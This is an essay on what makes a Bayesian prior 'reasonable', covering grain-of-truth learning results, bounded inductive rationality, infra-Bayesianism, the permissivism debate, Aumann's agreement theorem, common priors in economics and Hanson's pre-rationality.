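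Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Bayesian players who know the game and share an oracle converge to play like that of an ε-Nash equilibrium if they start from a suitable mixture over the whole set. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, although Bayesian theory does not require them to randomise.

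In 2016 Leike and colleagues claimed that their set contains the best strategies for "every lower semicomputable prior" over it. Wyeth and colleagues later made the same claim for "every reasonable prior over the class", but they never define "reasonable". Their construction requires that every strategy in the set have a positive weight and that the weights be lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach each of them from below, perhaps without ever determining how close it is. The weights may add up to less than 1, in which case the oracle helps make up the difference. Given the 2016 wording, "reasonable" presumably means only that a prior meets these two requirements.

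So a "reasonable" prior here is a regular one that a program can approximate. Ruth's prior could qualify even if she began with odds of 10^60 to one that Paul will show heads forever. A second result covers players who don't know what game they are in. It also requires that the weights add up to 1 and that a program can calculate them to any chosen precision. In this setting, players who use Thompson sampling converge, but players who maximise expected utility may not, even with a grain of truth, because they may avoid exploring.

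Some of the assumptions are fragile. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if we change the payoffs by small random amounts, rational players in games like matching pennies almost never learn to predict each other. A rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected value, and a random change almost certainly breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle influences the players' expectations enough to create exact ties. They admit that the assumption that everyone shares one oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest that members of a common culture might have something like it.

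Whether a prior meets the grain of truth condition also depends on other agents' priors. Ruth's prior about Paul has a grain of truth only if it allows for what he does, which depends on his own prior. If his prior about her changes, hers may fail the condition even though it has stayed the same. We can therefore use the condition to judge whether two priors suit each other, but not whether either is reasonable alone.

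### Rationality without a prior

We could require learning directly instead of looking for a prior that guarantees it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does this for agents with limited computing power. Bayesian theory treats an agent as if she knew every mathematical truth. Suppose she can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian theory requires her to work out the digit, which is almost certainly beyond any computer, so it seems sensible to take the 0.6.

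In their theory the agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, she chooses an option and estimates the reward she will get. A hypothesis also recommends an option each time and promises a reward. She must meet two requirements:

- In the long run, her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. She may go on rejecting it only if its record, the total of rewards minus promises on those tests, falls without limit.

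Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a series of bets. In round t, the agent can take the 2^t-th binary digit of pi or a sure amount x, which lies between 0 and 1 and varies from round to round. Nobody has proved that these digits behave like coin tosses, but they seem to, so suppose that she can't predict them and that her tests don't happen to favour 0s or 1s. Consider three hypotheses:

| Recommended option | Promised reward | Record after 1,000 tests, roughly |
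|---|---|---|
| The sure amount | x | 0 |
| The digit | 0.49 | +10 |
| The digit | 0.70 | −200 |

The first hypothesis always delivers exactly what it promises, so its record never falls and she can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, her estimate is therefore at least x. The second delivers slightly more than the 0.49 it promises, so her estimate must also eventually stay at 0.49 or higher. The same goes for hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit her estimate is at least 1/2. She can reject the third forever, as long as she keeps testing it from time to time.

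Her estimate must therefore approach at least 1/2 or x, whichever is larger. The first requirement means she has to earn what she estimates, so if she can't predict the digits, she must take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure amount when x is above it, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. She ends up betting as if each digit had a probability of 1/2, though nobody gave her a prior.

The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will choose. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if her program would choose the first and 0 otherwise. If she knew everything, including what she was about to choose, she would always prefer the option she was not about to choose, which is a contradiction. A bounded agent learns that the second option never pays when she takes it, so she chooses the first and gets 1/2.

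By this standard, something is wrong with the woman who fears a curse. If she expects disaster whenever she goes out with her umbrella intact, a hypothesis that predicts an ordinary day will keep predicting a higher reward than she estimates, so she must test it again and again. But Oesterheld and colleagues consider only agents who care about the reward from the present decision, whatever it does to later ones. They set traps aside, and if the curse were real, the requirement to keep testing would be terrible advice.

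### Describing only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, also departs from a single prior. They start from the fact that the world is far more complicated than any agent in it, so the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. In their theory, a hypothesis may describe only some features of the world and leave the rest open. It corresponds to a set of possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to the environments in the set. The agent judges a policy by its expected utility in the worst environment in the set.

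Suppose the woman with the umbrella considers the hypothesis that Sundays are always dry and that anything may happen on other days. With her original utilities, leaving the umbrella at home on Sundays gives her 4, and taking it on other days gives her at least 3. This guarantees her an average of about 3.14, compared with 3 if she always takes it. She benefits from the pattern she has noticed without needing a probability for rain on Monday. The theory is meant to ensure that if the world fits one of the agent's hypotheses, she learns to do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even if she could never describe the whole truth. Kosoy and Appel also modify the updating rule so that an agent who plans for the worst case doesn't later want to abandon her plan.

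The theory weakens the demand for a grain of truth, but someone still has to choose the sets and the weights on them. If the woman's set includes even one world, however far-fetched, in which the curse is real, the worst result of going out with her umbrella intact is −21, so she should break the umbrella.

### What a guarantee about the long run permits

Ruth could play the worse machine for a million years before switching to Thompson sampling and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike points out that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to such guarantees, so an agent "can be arbitrarily lazy". He also notes that the guarantee concerns only what happens eventually, although agents who discount the future care mostly about what happens soon. Oesterheld and colleagues accept the same limitation. Their agent must learn to bet on the digits of pi at even odds but needn't begin that way,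 and they argue that no theory could determine the odds at which we should bet today on an unproved conjecture.

Better guarantees exist for narrower problems. With k slot machines and m plays, some methods keep regret to roughly the square root of k × m, whatever the machines' chances of paying, so quadrupling the plays only about doubles the regret. A guarantee like this applies within a human lifetime, but it assumes that the machines' chances never change and that no play ruins the player. Leike finds that no such rate can cover all computable environments without further assumptions.

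Someone therefore has to decide which possibilities the guarantee should cover. Oesterheld and colleagues let the set of hypotheses be almost anything, such as all the computable ones or all computer programs of 8 megabytes, and compare it to the possibilities that a Bayesian's prior doesn't rule out. If the set is infinite, the agent must also test some hypotheses before others. One agent may try "emeralds are green" first and "emeralds are grue" a million rounds later, while another does the reverse. Both can meet the criterion, which doesn't specify an order, but they may bet very differently in 2100.

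## Whether reasonable agents may start from different priors

Most people would call an agent unreasonable if she expected emeralds to turn out grue. Ruth and Paul are a harder case. Before the draw, Ruth gave urn A a probability of 0.4 and Paul gave it 0.1. Suppose they have since told each other everything they know about the host and the game, and neither has changed their mind. Philosophers disagree about whether both could be fully rational.

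### One rational credence or several

Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, states the two positions precisely:

- Uniqueness: for any total body of evidence and any claim, exactly one credence in the claim is maximally rational.
- Permissivism: for at least one total body of evidence and at least one claim, more than one credence in the claim is maximally rational.

If uniqueness is true, at most one of Ruth and Paul is fully rational. Having no evidence also counts as a body of evidence, so uniqueness implies that there is only one fully rational initial prior, though someone can accept this without knowing which one it is. Anyone who thinks credences should match Timothy Williamson's evidential probabilities accepts uniqueness. Strict subjective Bayesians are the most extreme permissivists. Levinstein finds a moderate permissivism more natural, in which some coherent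 priors are irrational. For example, he thinks that anyone with our evidence must be more than 10 per cent confident that it will rain somewhere on earth in the next decade.

Permissivists often appeal to disagreements among experts. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) uses an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to conclude that most of them are irrational. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that people rarely share all their evidence, because they have led different lives. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case, since the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that any palaeontologist can read. If we also counted unrelated experience as relevant evidence, such as knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more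 relevant evidence than a philosopher who has shopped in more of those stores.

She also argues from precision. If uniqueness is true, there is exactly one real number that her credence that there are more than three hundred elephants should equal. There is also an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that someone must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to see what could make such facts true, or how anyone could discover them by reasoning. But this argument counts against exact numbers more than against uniqueness. A defender could reply that some evidence supports a range of probabilities and that everyone should adopt the same range. The argument also justifies only a little leeway, because we can see that 0.1 is too low for the elephants without knowing the exact number.

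### Whether leeway makes belief arbitrary

The philosopher Roger White began the current debate in 2005 with an attack on permissivism. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Studying the evidence then seems no more likely to lead her to the truth than taking a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. If she knows this, it is hard to see why she should trust the belief she ends up with.

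Ye (2019) frames the argument around her reasons for keeping the belief. She might keep it because she is used to it, because it helps her sleep or because she tossed a coin. None of these reasons bears on whether the defendant is guilty, so it seems she should suspend judgement. Permissivism would then be unstable, because two rational beliefs would stop being rational as soon as she learned that both were rational. This last step is less convincing for credences. If Ruth and Paul gave up 0.4 and 0.1, they would need another number, and 0.5, which looks most neutral, is further from Paul's credence than Ruth's is.

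Schoenfield replies that the juror's belief isn't arbitrary from her own point of view. People form opinions from evidence using epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian are her prior and the conditional probabilities that go with it. A person is confident that her own standards will tend to make her confident of truths and doubtful of falsehoods. If the juror switched to the other belief, she would adopt one that is probably false by her own standards. This gives her a reason to keep her belief, which a pill or a coin toss wouldn't give her.

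We can see this in Ruth's and Paul's credences after the red ball, which were 2/3 and 1/4. If we measure accuracy as 1 minus the squared distance from the truth, they expect the following:

| | Expected accuracy of 2/3 | Expected accuracy of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from Ruth's credence | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Calculated from Paul's credence | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Each of them expects to be less accurate after switching priors, but so does every coherent agent, including the woman who fears a curse. So the reply may explain why people needn't abandon a permitted prior, but it can't help us tell which priors are permitted. Simpson argues in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection* that Schoenfield's appeal to standards is promising but falls short. In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham defends permissivism differently, by arguing that four of White's arguments against it fail.

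In the abstract of a talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that on at least some views the dispute is "dangerously close to being merely verbal". The dispute would be merely verbal if both sides gave Ruth and Paul the same advice and disagreed only about whether to call them both rational, but not if the answer affects what Ruth should do when she learns Paul's opinion.

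### Learning that another rational person disagrees

Many philosophers think that if permissivism is true, Ruth may ignore Paul's opinion. She already knows that her credence is rational, and learning that his is rational too doesn't change that. Levinstein argues against this even though he accepts permissivism for the sake of argument. Suppose Ruth and Paul are about to serve on a jury. Both are perfectly rational, they will hear the same evidence, and she plans to keep her own credence whatever his turns out to be. The argument has four steps:

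1. Ruth will conditionalize on what she hears. So before the trial, on the supposition that she will end up 70 per cent sure of guilt, her credence in guilt is 0.7.
2. She plans to ignore Paul. So on the supposition that she will end up at 0.7 and he will end up at 0.4, her credence in guilt is still 0.7. The same is true for any other pair of numbers.
3. It follows that once she knows her own credence, she thinks that Paul's provides no further information about whether the defendant is guilty.
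4. But Paul is as rational as she is and will have the same evidence, and she has no evidence that she is better at finding the truth.

The third step is a strong claim. Levinstein illustrates it with a doctor who orders two tests for a disease. A positive result on the first would make her 70 per cent sure that the patient has it, but the second is so much better that she will ignore the first once she has both results. To ignore Paul, Ruth has to regard him as the first test and herself as the second. Being somewhat better than him isn't enough, because someone who has seen a poll of 5,000 voters can still learn from a poll of 500.

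Small differences between priors can also produce extreme disagreements. Suppose there are 500 independent claims, and Ruth gives each a probability of 0.6 while Paul gives each 0.4. Ruth is more than 99.999 per cent sure that at least 251 of them are true, and Paul gives this a probability of about two in a million. If both priors are reasonable, Ruth could bet her life savings on it while admitting that betting against it would have been just as rational.

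Levinstein needs to assume only that rational people may conditionalize, so his argument is unaffected if a permissivist denies that they have to. The third step has a more serious problem. If Ruth already knew Paul's prior and had heard the same evidence, she could work out his credence, so she would learn nothing new from hearing it. The only thing she could still learn from is the fact that Paul started with that prior. If this fact is no evidence about the defendant, she is right to ignore his credence, however rational he is.

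Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Ruth should move somewhat towards Paul. Levinstein's second argument goes further. Its main premise is that at least one irrational agent ought to defer to rationality. If this agent learned that some prior was rational, she would add her own evidence to it and adopt the resulting credences. If she learned that prior R was rational, and then that prior S was too, she would end up with the credences that R recommends given both discoveries. If she learned the same things in the opposite order, she would end up with the credences that S recommends. But the order shouldn't matter, so R and S must recommend the same credences given both discoveries. On this argument, rational priors can differ only while the people who hold them don't know that the others are rational. Once they do know, uniqueness holds and permissivism doesn't.

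A permissivist can reject the premise. Perhaps every irrational prior has some defect, but a rational prior isn't automatically better than every irrational one. The accuracy argument for the probability axioms works this way. An incoherent pair of credences in a claim and its negation is sure to be less accurate than some coherent pair, but not less accurate than every coherent pair. If the claim is true, credences of 0.75 in it and 0.30 in its negation are much more accurate than 0.1 and 0.9, which obey the axioms. Someone who learned only that a pair of credences was coherent would have no reason to adopt that pair.

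Levinstein prefers another reply, that Ruth's attraction to her prior is itself evidence that the prior is accurate. Some gamblers are good at picking horses but can't explain how they do it. In Levinstein's main example, two children share all their evidence and bet their lunch money on how objects and other children will behave. Max has the one perfectly rational initial prior. Eve has an unjustified prior, but evolution has given her accurate opinions about these matters. After losing a lot of money, Max should start to defer to her. If an irrational prior can be reliable, one rational prior can be more reliable than another, and Ruth may be entitled to think that hers is the more reliable one. But she would lose this entitlement if she learned that someone had chosen her prior at random.

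### Common priors in economics

Economists reached a similar question through game theory. In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi wanted to analyse games in which the players don't know each other's aims or information. Each player has beliefs about the others, beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi simplified this by imagining that chance first assigns each player a type, which includes everything she knows privately. All the players know the probability of each combination of types. Each then learns her own type and conditionalizes on it, so any difference between the players' beliefs comes from a difference in their information.

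The common prior assumption is that every agent's beliefs result from updating the same prior. Uniqueness implies that fully rational agents satisfy this assumption, but the assumption doesn't imply uniqueness, because agents can share a prior that isn't the only rational one.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". If Ruth and Paul have the same prior, and their credences in some claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that the other knows it, both know that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

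Suppose the host draws one of four tickets at random, and tickets 1 and 4 win a prize. He tells Ruth whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Paul only whether it is 4. Both know the rules and give each ticket a prior probability of 1/4.

| Ticket drawn | Prize | Tickets Ruth thinks possible | Her credence in a prize | Tickets Paul thinks possible | His credence in a prize |
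|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

The host draws ticket 1. Ruth's credence in a prize is 1/2 and Paul's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But their credences aren't common knowledge, because Paul thinks the ticket may be 3, in which case Ruth would think it may be 4 and wouldn't know his credence.

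Ruth and Paul now take turns announcing their credences. Ruth announces 1/2, which she would do whatever the ticket was, so Paul learns nothing. He announces 1/3, which rules out ticket 4. Ruth had already ruled it out, so she says 1/2 again. If the ticket had been 3, she would now have known it and announced 0, so Paul can rule out ticket 3. Only tickets 1 and 2 are left, and his credence rises to 1/2. They now agree, though neither has told the other what the host said.

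The proof of the theorem starts with the tickets that Ruth and Paul commonly know to be the only possible ones, which at the end are tickets 1 and 2. Ruth's information divides this set into groups. If her credence is common knowledge, it is the same for every group, so it equals the prior probability of a prize given the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Paul. Since they have the same prior, their credences are equal.

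The last step fails if their priors differ. After the red ball, Ruth and Paul can keep announcing their probabilities for urn A, 2/3 and 1/4, without either learning anything. They would also both gladly accept a bet in which Ruth pays Paul 46 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the urn is A, since each expects to gain about 21 cents. Two people with a common prior would never make such a bet if it was common knowledge that both expected to gain from it.

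### Objections to the common prior assumption

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris asked why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Savage's theorem derives both from an agent's preferences, and nobody thinks that rational people must all like the same things. Morris also discussed a simple argument that he called perhaps the most compelling one against the common prior assumption. People with a common prior could never publicly disagree, but people who seem rational do so constantly, so a theory that assumes a common prior will fail to explain important features of the world.

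Public disagreement is a good objection to the common prior assumption if the assumption is supposed to describe people. It is a weaker objection to the claim that rational people would have a common prior, because those who publicly disagree may be less rational than they seem. Economists also worry that without the assumption, their models will allow any behaviour at all. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in arguing that this fear is exaggerated.

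Faruk Gul, another economist, published a different objection in 1998. Sometimes there is an earlier time when everyone has the same information, as before the host draws a ticket, but in many situations there is no such time. People just have beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs, and an economist describes these by inventing a set of possible states and a prior over them. The prior is then part of the economist's notation. We can't justify giving everyone the same prior by saying that people would have agreed before they learned anything, because nobody was ever in that position.

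Aumann's reply the same year rested on the view that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This is close to uniqueness itself, so it won't persuade a permissivist. The dispute also affects Aumann's work on correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following the signal she gets from a shared random source, as drivers do at traffic lights. He argued that Bayesian rationality leads to this kind of play, but Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, notes that this claim depends on the common prior assumption. Without it, Ruth and Paul could both play matching pennies firmly believing they would win, and both would be maximising expected utility.

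### Asking where a prior came from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson tries to justify common priors without assuming that the same information must lead to the same beliefs. He considers someone who is convinced that fleas sing and learns that he believes this only because of an experiment on his brain. Keeping the belief seems irrational. Hanson proposes that a prior should be consistent with what its owner believes about how he came to have it.

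Standard models can't express this idea, because they treat every agent's prior as common knowledge, which leaves no room for uncertainty about who has which prior. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage at which Paul doesn't yet know which priors he and everyone else will get. His beliefs at this stage are his pre-prior, written q. Paul is pre-rational if, for every event E and every possible assignment of priors,

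q(E given that assignment) = the probability of E under the prior that the assignment gives to Paul

Paul's prior must be what he would get by starting from his pre-prior and learning which priors he and the others had received. This condition constrains only how Paul's own beliefs relate to each other, so it allows people to have different pre-priors.

Suppose that Paul is an optimist and his sister is a pessimist because they inherited different genes, and that each had an equal chance of inheriting either parent's gene. If Paul is pre-rational, his pre-prior must make success more probable if he inherits the optimism gene than if he inherits the pessimism gene, because his prior would differ between the two cases. But once his gene is known, his sister's must provide no further evidence about anything else. So he has to believe that he was more likely to get the optimism gene in situations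 where optimism was right, and that his sister's gene was correlated with the facts only through its correlation with his. The laws of inheritance apply equally to both siblings, so they give him no reason to believe this. If he accepts those laws, he can be pre-rational only if his prior doesn't depend on which gene he got.

Paul learned about genetics long after he was born, so he couldn't have used it at the earlier stage. Hanson deals with this by adding the same background information to both sides of the condition. He concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. They can still disagree if each thinks his own prior had a special origin, as Levinstein's permissivist must think. The argument is impressive because it assumes so little, but its conclusion depends on how people actually got their priors. It rules out Paul's disagreement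 with his sister, but not Max's with Eve, whose prior did have a special connection to the facts.

### A robot with a random prior

The computer engineer Wei Dai worked through a simpler case in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*. A programmer is building a robot that must predict a coin toss. He tosses a second coin to decide whether the robot's prior probability of heads will be 0.6 or 0.4. The two tosses are independent. The robot gets 0.6 and then learns how the programmer chose.

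To be pre-rational, the robot needs a pre-prior that gives heads on the first coin a probability of 0.6 if the programmer chose the first prior and 0.4 if he chose the second. If each choice was equally likely, the robot would have to believe that, if the first coin lands heads, there is a 60 per cent chance that the second coin gave it the first prior. But it knows that the coins are independent, so it can't be pre-rational.

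Dai asked what the robot should do about this. Hanson suggested that it should change its prior to whatever its pre-prior recommends. Dai replied that this wouldn't help. If the robot gives heads a probability of 0.6 and knows that the programmer's choice is irrelevant, its pre-prior will also give heads 0.6, whichever prior the programmer chose, so consulting it changes nothing. In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai tentatively suggested that the robot could reason about the version of itself with the other prior. The two versions are so alike that if one moved to 0.5, the other would too, and no other number has this symmetry.

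Dai also objected that the same reasoning seems to apply to values. Genes influence what people want as well as what they believe, so perhaps we should all have the same utilities, which he considered absurd. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world and values are about the person who has them. If Paul's genes had been different and the world the same, he wouldn't want his beliefs about the world to be different, but it seems reasonable for his values to differ. This distinction is sensible, but it relies on separating beliefs from values, which Savage's theorem does only under assumptions about how an agent's utilities work.

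Abram Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* examines the exchange. Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with Dai's robot, even though it breaks no law of probability. But no real agent has a pre-prior, so he finds it unclear why a condition stated in terms of one should matter to her. He also asks what an agent must already believe for learning about her origins to make her pre-rational. In his example, cosmic rays sometimes alter a robot's memory, and its designer could give it beliefs that lead it to repair itself when it finds evidence of damage. This robot can correct a corrupted belief because its designer decided beforehand what would count as corruption, whereas Dai's robot has no such beliefs.

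Hanson replied that he was only adding one more constraint on rationality, and that it is too much to ask for a method of becoming fully rational from any starting point. Demski accepted part of this, since John Nash didn't have to explain how players reach an equilibrium when he first defined one. But Demski thinks it will count against the condition if nobody can ever explain how an agent could become pre-rational.

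### Agreement and good sense

Suppose everyone in a town shares the woman's fear of the curse. They all have the same prior, so they satisfy the common prior assumption and Aumann's theorem applies to them. They may also be pre-rational, because if their genes and upbringing could have produced no other prior, pre-rationality requires only that their pre-priors agree with this one. Dai noted that his robot could easily be pre-rational if the programmer had chosen between two identical priors, which is true however absurd those priors are.

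Compromise doesn't guarantee a sensible prior either. A commenter on Demski's post imagined people who each get their initial credence in a claim by rolling a die and dividing the result by ten. The average is 0.35. Demski replied that moving to the average reduces the expected squared error. In this example, the reduction is about 0.03, whether the claim is true or false. So each person has a reason to move to the average if nothing better is available. But they would then all give 0.35 to "the earth is flat", and also to "the earth is not flat" if they rolled separately for each.

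A disagreement also doesn't show that any particular person's prior is defective. Another commenter, on Dai's first post, described a lottery whose prize is a kit for building an AI. Riana wins and builds an AI that gives any future lottery ticket a one in a thousand chance of winning, which is correct. If Sally had won, she would have built one that gave her own tickets a one in ten chance. Riana's AI knows that it owes its prior to luck, but it would be foolish for it to compromise with the AI Sally would have built.

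Hanson accepted that an agent who thinks "If I'd have been programmed by a crazy person, I'd have crazy beliefs" isn't pre-rational by his definition. He said he wanted to show that people who aren't crazy, and who all believe that none of them is, don't agree to disagree. His argument therefore applies to a group whose members already accept one another's priors as sane. It can push Ruth and Paul toward a common prior, since they have no reason to think either of them was luckier in theirs, but it doesn't determine whether that prior should be 0.4, 0.1 or something else.

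## Why "reasonable" has no agreed definition

Nobody has found a definition of a "sane" or "reasonable" prior that everyone accepts. This may be because people mean different things by the word, or because they mean one thing with vague boundaries. Another possibility is that they want a combination of qualities that no prior can have. Or calling a prior reasonable may be a way of recommending it, so that proposing any definition means taking a side on which priors to use.

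If the dispute over "reasonable" came only from ambiguity, using a separate word for each meaning would end it. If it came from vagueness, people would agree about clear cases and argue only about borderline ones.

### Several meanings

Whether a prior counts as reasonable can depend on which meaning of the word is used. A demon deceives Ben, so his credences constantly lead him astray, even though they fit together and respond sensibly to how things look to him. Someone who judges priors by coherence or evidence will call Ben's priors reasonable, but someone who judges them by success won't. The verdicts are reversed for people who believe, against all the evidence, that the moon landings were a hoax, if they turn out to be right.

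The word "reason" is ambiguous in a similar way. Fogal and Worsnip add a second case to the one about the barman. Someone believes that some petrol is gin and tonic, even though it looks and smells like petrol and is standing in a mechanic's garage. He has strong reason not to drink it if we go by the facts or by his evidence, but strong reason to drink it if we go by his beliefs. Similarly, the woman who fears a curse has reason to break her umbrella only if we go by her beliefs.

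"Reasonable" can also describe a person. Someone who believes in a curse because she grew up in a town where everybody fears it may still listen to objections, answer them honestly and deal fairly with her neighbours. We might well call her reasonable even though we think her belief is not.

This last meaning is prominent in ordinary speech. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked 239 online workers for the first three words that came to mind for people who behave rationally, and for people who behave reasonably. Participants described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but they more often called rational people logical and analytical, and reasonable people honest, kind and fair.

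Participants also expected reasonable and rational people to act differently. In the dictator game, one player divides ten dollars with a stranger, who must accept the offer. Across three experiments, participants expected a reasonable person to give between 7 and 20 per cent more than a rational one. In another study, 387 people predicted choices in a prisoner's dilemma. About half expected a rational player to cooperate, while 78 per cent expected a reasonable player to. Participants tended to want a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side.

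Grossmann and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with about 600 people in Pakistan, including bank employees, street merchants and villagers who mostly barter. The overall pattern was the same, though the difference in expected giving among the bank employees could have been due to chance. They also examined more than five billion words of online news. Of the hundred nouns that most often followed "reasonable", 40 per cent had to do with circumstances or other people, such as "precaution" and "discretion", compared with 4 per cent of those that followed "rational". Writers were 3.84 times as likely to put "a" before "reasonable" as before "rational", and 1.41 times as likely to put "the" before "rational" as before "reasonable".

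The preference for "a reasonable decision" suggests that people think several decisions can be reasonable at once, as permissivists say about credences. But these studies are about people and choices, mostly choices about sharing, and none of them covered probabilities. When philosophers want priors to be reasonable, they don't mean "reasonable" in the sense of kind or generous. The studies show that our sense of the word comes largely from cases that have little to do with priors, so it may be a poor guide to which priors are reasonable.

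Lawyers have a similar problem, because many laws require people to take reasonable care or to act within a reasonable time. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) write that legal theorists often assume the term is "vague and variegated", with no essential core. They tested this with a survey experiment on 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Lithuania and the United States, and report a subtle common core in how people judge what is reasonable. If they are right, the word is less ambiguous than many lawyers thought, at least when people apply it to conduct.

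Ambiguity causes some of the disagreement but can't be the main cause. If we called priors "coherent", "supported" or "reliable" instead of "reasonable", we could stop arguing about Ben, whose beliefs are coherent and supported but not reliable. But we would still disagree about emeralds. Someone who expects them to be green and someone who expects them to be grue can mean the same thing by "supported by the evidence", and each will say that the evidence supports his own view.

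### Blurred boundaries

Suppose a man believes that a secret society controls the weather. Most people would say that 1/2 is far too high a prior for this theory and that one in a million is not. If we lower his prior from 1/2 by a millionth at a time, it reaches one in a million after 499,999 steps, so it seems that one of those steps must have made it reasonable. But it is hard to believe that 0.010001 is unreasonable and 0.01 is reasonable, and the same is true of any other two priors a millionth apart.

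Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the same thing happens if we remove grains from a heap of sand and ask when it stops being a heap. Some think there is an exact boundary but we can't know where it is. Others think cases in the middle are neither clearly one thing nor clearly the other.

On the second view, we could describe the reasonable priors as a set with blurred edges. Suppose that a prior for the umbrella curse is clearly permitted up to 0.001 and clearly forbidden above 0.01, with doubtful cases in between. The woman should break her umbrella only if her probability for the curse is above 1/5, so she shouldn't break it, wherever the exact boundary is. But if the disaster she fears had a utility of −996 instead of −21, the threshold would be 0.005, which is in the doubtful range, and whether she should break the umbrella could depend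 on where the boundary is.

A blurred set is therefore useful for many decisions. It's unclear exactly where the doubtful cases begin, but the bigger problem is that people don't agree even roughly on which cases are doubtful. "Tall" is vague too, yet everyone agrees that it depends on height and that a man of seven feet is tall. A strict subjective Bayesian would allow the man who fears the dentists to have any prior on the staircase, including 1/2. Vagueness doesn't explain her disagreement with everyone else, because they disagree about a clear case.

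### Criteria that conflict

People who judge priors by different criteria will naturally reach different verdicts. Consider four priors:

- The dogmatic prior keeps an agent pulling the left lever forever by threatening hell for any departure.
- The prior that never learns gives every sequence of coin tosses the same probability.
- The "grue" prior favours short programs, but on a machine where "grue" takes a shorter program than "green".
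- The local prior matches the weather in one town. It gives rain a probability of 1/10 each day, whatever happened on other days, and gives snow zero because it never snows there.

| | Dogmatic prior | Prior that never learns | "Grue" prior | Local prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regularity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry | No | Yes | No | No |
| Simplicity | On its own machine | No | On its own machine | No |
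| Reliability | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed learning | For prediction only | No | For prediction only | No |

Regularity here means giving a positive probability to every computable possibility or, for the coin, to every finite run of tosses. Symmetry means treating the basic alternatives alike, such as the two levers or the two sides of the coin. The entries for reliability assume a world without hell, where coins may be biased and emeralds stay green.

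All four priors are coherent, and each meets at least one other criterion. The local prior works in the same way as the prior that never learns, since both treat each new case as independent of the others, with a fixed chance. The local prior does well because its fixed chance happens to be right for its town. If someone who held it moved to a place where it rains every other day, she would still expect rain one day in ten, however long she lived there.

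Some of the criteria conflict in their strict forms, though the table alone doesn't prove this, because a fifth prior might meet them all. If symmetry requires every sequence of tosses to be equally probable, only the prior that never learns is symmetrical. If reliability is about nearby worlds, the most reliable prior gives zero probability to everything that happens only in distant worlds, which regularity forbids. No prior guarantees that an agent who maximises expected utility will learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Carnap's successors found further conflicts among principles that look sensible on their own.

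Relaxing the criteria avoids some of the conflicts that rule out every prior under the strict versions, but it admits far too many priors. Laplace's prior for a coin is coherent, gives every finite run of tosses a positive probability, treats heads and tails alike and converges on the coin's bias as tosses accumulate. It doesn't favor simple laws, but perhaps a reasonable prior doesn't have to. Jeffreys's prior meets the same criteria, and so does a prior from Carnap's family with λ set at 10^60, whose predictions would not change noticeably over a lifetime of tosses.

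Someone therefore has to decide which criteria matter most and how far to relax the others. A clear purpose often makes this easy. A forecaster who will never leave her town has good reason to choose the local prior, while an engineer sending a probe to an unknown planet needs one that can adapt to new data. They don't really disagree, because they want different things. But an initial prior has to serve every purpose its owner will have, so she can't choose it based on any single purpose.

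### A word that recommends

When people call a prior reasonable, they usually mean that it is good enough to rely on. In *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, Baumgartner and Kneer (2023) set out some distinctions that philosophers draw between evaluative and descriptive terms. "Good" is a thin term, which evaluates something without saying what is good about it. "Brave" is a thick term, which praises someone for a particular quality, strength in the face of danger. "Yellow" only describes. "Rainy" also describes, but it often has bad associations, except in cases such as a farmer facing a drought.

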